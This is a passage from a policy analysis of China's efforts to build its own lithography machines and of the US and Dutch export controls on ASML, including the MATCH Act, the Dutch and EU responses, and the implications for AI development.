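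The news fits the base rates fairly well. AI Futures Project expected China to have a machine in 2027 similar to one ASML shipped in 2009. If the 2026 machine is already that good, and progress from there matches ASML's, commercial 7 nm production would come between 2032 and 2035, a year earlier than previously estimated.

It is less clear how much of the machines is made in China. Aishengna has absorbed staff from Yuliangsheng, a start-up that helped develop China's first advanced DUV machine, which SMIC and Huawei are testing. Citing the Financial Times, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that this machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells them only to ASML. If the lenses came from dismantled or second-hand machines, China could run short of them before reaching large-scale production.

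Another Chinese toolmaker, SMEE, says that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its machines for printing wafers come from China and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage is a weak measure of independence, since a machine is useless if even one essential part, such as the lens, is unavailable. SMEE also has a poor record. It built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold hardly any of these machines.

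In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and identifies power and long-term stability as the main problems. ASML's first EUV machines for high-volume production used sources of about 250 watts. Photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer.

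### From a working machine to a working factory

A prototype has to print a pattern only once, but a production machine has to print it on thousands of wafers, quickly and with few breakdowns, and align each exposure with the ones below it to within a few nanometres. Multipatterning adds more exposures to align.

Toolmakers solve these problems in their customers' fabs, using data from real wafers. ASML did so with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the world's best chipmakers. Chinese chipmakers are less experienced and have been reluctant to try Chinese lithography machines. In 2023 one Chinese executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". If a wafer fails, engineers also have to work out whether lithography or another step caused the failure, which is harder when yields are already low. AI Futures Project therefore recommends watching how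 many Chinese machines go into fabs and paying little attention to announcements.

### What could make the forecasts wrong

China could go faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. China can also take machines apart, hire ASML's engineers and steal its secrets. Hackers from China have already broken into ASML several times. Money is less of a constraint too. The third round of China's state chip fund has $48 billion to invest, with lithography among its stated targets.

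AI is a newer reason to expect faster progress. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI agents can help write, and better simulations could replace some physical tests. How much this helps depends on how much of the work is waiting for experiments. ASML took about 13 years to get from demonstration machines to commercial production. If half of that time went on software, design and analysis, and AI made this part ten times faster, China would need about seven years and would reach commercial production in 2032 instead of 2038. If the share was only a quarter, China would need about ten years and would reach it in 2035. Nobody has measured the share, so AI adds a lot of uncertainty to any forecast based on ASML's history.

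China could also use a different light source. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and have reportedly received money for a test site. In the United States, xLight is developing an accelerator that would supply light to ASML's machines, so its success would help the company. The start-up Substrate hopes to replace ASML's machines with X-ray lithography, which researchers explored in the 1990s. AI Futures Project is very sceptical that any of these technologies will arrive soon.

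Other problems could hold China back. Its optics and laser suppliers have far less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf, and export controls on other tools make it harder to set up a production line where it could test an EUV machine.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Critics say tighter controls push China to develop its own machines sooner. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) counters that China has wanted self-sufficiency for more than a decade and that new restrictions won't change its goal. The dates support this, since China founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines, and a 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

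But before the controls, China had made very little progress towards self-sufficiency in lithography. Chinese fabs had good reason to buy from ASML while they could, and Chinese toolmakers could not improve their machines without customers. The controls changed this. Huawei turned to domestic equipment after losing access to TSMC in 2020, and SiCarrier, the parent company of Yuliangsheng, was founded the following year. Chinese firms' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, mostly outside lithography. The critics are probably right that the controls made China try harder, although it already wanted self-sufficiency.

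Controls also make it harder for China to develop its own lithography machines. CNAS argues that a ban on servicing China's DUV machines would seriously degrade them within a year and force the country's few lithography engineers to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. But sales give Chinese engineers machines to copy. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools to use in its own fabs and to reverse-engineer.

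A ban on ASML's remaining DUV sales to China would help Chinese toolmakers if their main problem is a lack of customers, because Chinese fabs would have no alternative to their machines. It would slow them down if they are held back more by a lack of parts and know-how. The Zeiss lenses and the prototype's dependence on former ASML staff suggest that parts and know-how still matter more, at least for the next few years. This argument applies mainly to DUV, since ASML already sells no EUV machines to China.

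If UBS is right, China could replace ASML's immersion DUV machines by about 2031, several years before it has a viable EUV machine. It would still depend on Japan for photoresist. Chinese producers have less than 1 per cent of the market even for DUV resists, and have barely begun research on EUV resists.

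## Who controls ASML's exports

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the US government claims authority over many of the same machines. Whether the controls last until China has its own machines depends on both governments and also on ASML, which decides how hard to push for sales that the rules still allow.

### The rules from 2019 to 2024

The Dutch government has licensed no EUV machines for China since 2019, so later disputes have mostly been about immersion DUV machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to restrict theirs. President Biden raised immersion DUV with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and later that month the two governments reached a deal that they never published.

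The rules that followed sort ASML's immersion machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns one pattern on top of another. A lower number is better. Dylan gives the sequence:

| Date | Government | What the rule covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less (NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) |
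| October 2023 | United States | Immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i, if they were going to fabs that make advanced chips |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Immersion machines in the same range, above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm |
| December 2024 | United States | ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

The Dutch rule of 2023 left the NXT:1980i on sale. The American rule, which extended to Dutch machines, closed part of that gap, but a Chinese fab that made only older chips could still order the NXT:1980i. When the Dutch government adopted the same overlay range in 2024, the United States stopped applying its own rule to those exports.

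### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export law can apply to goods made abroad if they contain controlled American content. It normally exempts products with only a small share of that content, known as the de minimis share. In October 2023 the United States set that share at zero for the immersion machines covered by its new rule, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under American law.

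The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product, even one with no American parts, if the company making it uses American technology or software, or a factory or major component that itself comes from American technology. The United States used this rule for its December 2024 controls.

ASML's machines are subject to American law on both grounds, since Cymer makes their light sources in California and ASML builds its EUV machines under an American licence. Replacing those suppliers would take many years and might not free ASML from American law, because its machines are full of chips and, as Dylan points out, engineers design chips with American software. A bill now before the US Congress would explicitly cover foreign machines containing chips that American technology probably helped to design or make, which would include almost all modern machines.

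A Dutch court might not accept such a broad claim, but ASML still could not finish its EUV machines if the United States stopped Cymer from supplying light sources.

### Whether ASML gave the Dutch any leverage

Governments outside the United States and China are interested in ASML for their own reasons. Many want "sovereign AI", which Dylan defines as the ability to make advanced AI follow a country's own laws and values and to earn money from it at home. Some try to build the whole supply chain, which is expensive and leaves them dependent on imported chips. Others hope to control one step that the great powers can't do without. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has called this an "ASML strategy".

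Dylan tested the idea by interviewing senior former US and Dutch officials who took part in the 2022–2024 negotiations, and published the results in the newsletter *Features and Targets* as a preview of a longer paper. If any middle power could use a chokepoint to influence the United States, the Netherlands should have been able to. Its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that the Americans could not simply impose changes because "the Americans need us too."

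Some of the evidence supports her. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, at a cost to companies such as Lam Research. A senior Commerce Department official called this a "down payment" to allies who wanted the United States to bear some of the burden. The Dutch had also complained that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV, and the US controls addressed that complaint.

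The Dutch also seemed to gain time before the restrictions took full effect. Their rules came five months after the January 2023 deal, and in September the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

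Dylan concludes that most of this was not leverage. The United States would have restricted its own toolmakers only if it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The extra shipments surprised both the Dutch government and the Americans. One US official said that when the Americans complained, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, blamed the Dutch government. The Dutch soon revoked licences for two of the restricted models.

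Former US officials told Dylan they could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with its allies, and partly because they feared foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

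From this Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power has to meet to get leverage from a chokepoint:

- It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand the leading power's retaliation, at least for as long as the dispute lasts.

The Netherlands meets the first condition for EUV, though less clearly for immersion DUV, where Nikon also sells machines. It probably fails the third, because the United States could respond to a halt in EUV deliveries by cutting off ASML's supply of parts, or by pressuring Dutch banks or the country's defence.

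The interviews are weaker evidence about what the Americans feared than about what they did. Dylan does not say how many people took part, and all of them described events after the fact. Officials who got most of what they wanted may have forgotten earlier worries or preferred not to mention them. The Dutch never seriously threatened to withhold EUV machines, so the case can't show how Washington would have reacted to such a threat. The second condition may be easier to meet now than in 2022, because American AI companies need far more chips and ASML can't keep up with demand.

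Even if Dylan is right about retaliation, the Dutch benefited from American restraint. The US government valued the alliance enough to wait, and ASML sold dozens of machines in the meantime. That benefit depended on an administration that cared about its allies' consent.

### The MATCH Act

Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. It would require US officials to ask the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking equipment to match American controls on China by a set deadline. If a country missed the deadline, the officials would have to apply American controls to its machines. They could lift these controls once the country adopted equivalent rules.

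The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as drafted before its introduction, differs in ways that matter to ASML from a second version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the bill's lead sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered later in April.

| Term | Original bill | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
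| New machines for China | Officials refuse licences | Officials normally refuse licences |
| Immersion DUV | Every machine, regardless of overlay | Machines listed by export-control number |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | Officials refuse licences | Companies need a licence |

Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China and would expire after five years. They define servicing to include repairs, training, remote troubleshooting and software updates.

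The original deadline looks tight. Even after agreeing to the January 2023 deal, the Dutch needed about five months to turn it into rules. They took about 11 months to match the American rule of October 2023.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the conservative group American Compass. Supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Baumgartner proposed this in the House in June, again with 240 days for allies, in the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-July senators planned to include it in their version too, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). American Compass describes the Senate's text as stronger than the one the House committee approved.

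The bill gained support in November after reports of suspected Chinese spying connected to Nvidia. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. Congress had not voted as of 7 December. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that a vote was due later that month.

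### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders, which it called "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He said the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year.

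The loss might be smaller than that figure suggests. In early December JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent to allow for the bill. ASML still has reason to fight it, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has repeated the warning that limits on sales would speed up Chinese competitors' progress.

So far the Dutch have tried persuasion. In June they joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, hoping to convince Congress that it could trust them without new restrictions. Members of the Dutch parliament have written to Congress, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, has sought support from France and other European countries, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to lobby in Washington in the second week of December. None of these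 efforts involves a threat to withhold EUV machines, which is what one would expect from Dylan's account.

Sjoerdsma told parliament that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass and working with Brussels, but Quell's report of the debate mentions no specific countermeasure. The European Union has two laws it could try to use. One, the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, and the European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the list. If the act were added, ASML would break European law if it obeyed the American rules and could lose American parts if it didn't.

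The EU could respond to the MATCH Act with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023. The instrument lets the EU impose tariffs and limit trade in services or access to public contracts when a foreign country uses trade to force a policy choice on a member state. Using it would require support from a large majority of EU governments, many of which depend on American military protection. The EU could make the Act costly for the United States, but it would be taking a much larger risk than the Netherlands has taken alone.

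### What shared control means for AI safety

Either the US or the Dutch government can block a sale to China, but keeping a policy in place for years is harder. The United States needs Dutch officials to enforce the rules and ASML to follow them willingly, and in 2023 ASML sold heavily before a deadline. In practice, ASML's position is useful for purposes that Washington, The Hague and the company all support, or at least accept under pressure.

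So far those purposes have been about national security. The MATCH Act's opening section says that AI is changing "military affairs and the balance of power" and that America and its allies should protect their advantage. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the chairman promoted the bill as part of an effort to keep America ahead in an "AI Arms Race". The April substitute also protects commercial interests by forbidding officials to extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

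Neither version of the bill mentions the danger that people might lose control of AI, and neither would limit sales to TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Restricting ASML's sales to restrain AI development in general would cost the company most of its EUV business. If the US or Dutch government came to see advanced AI itself as a security threat, it might be able to use its existing export powers to impose such restrictions. It would still have to persuade the other government, or force it to go along at the expense of both countries' companies.

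Some people concerned about AI safety support selective denial anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies would give democracies a lead they could use to develop AI more carefully. Anthropic would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty instead uses denial to encourage countries to sign, by making access to the equipment a benefit of joining.

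The MATCH Act could lengthen the American lead, especially if a loss of servicing shut down Chinese production lines. It would be less useful for bargaining with China, because officials could lift the controls on an ally's machines only if the ally adopted its own, not in exchange for Chinese concessions on AI. To offer China immersion machines or servicing under the original version, a president would probably have to get Congress to change the law or wait five years for it to expire. The April substitute is more flexible, because officials could still license servicing and make exceptions for new machines.
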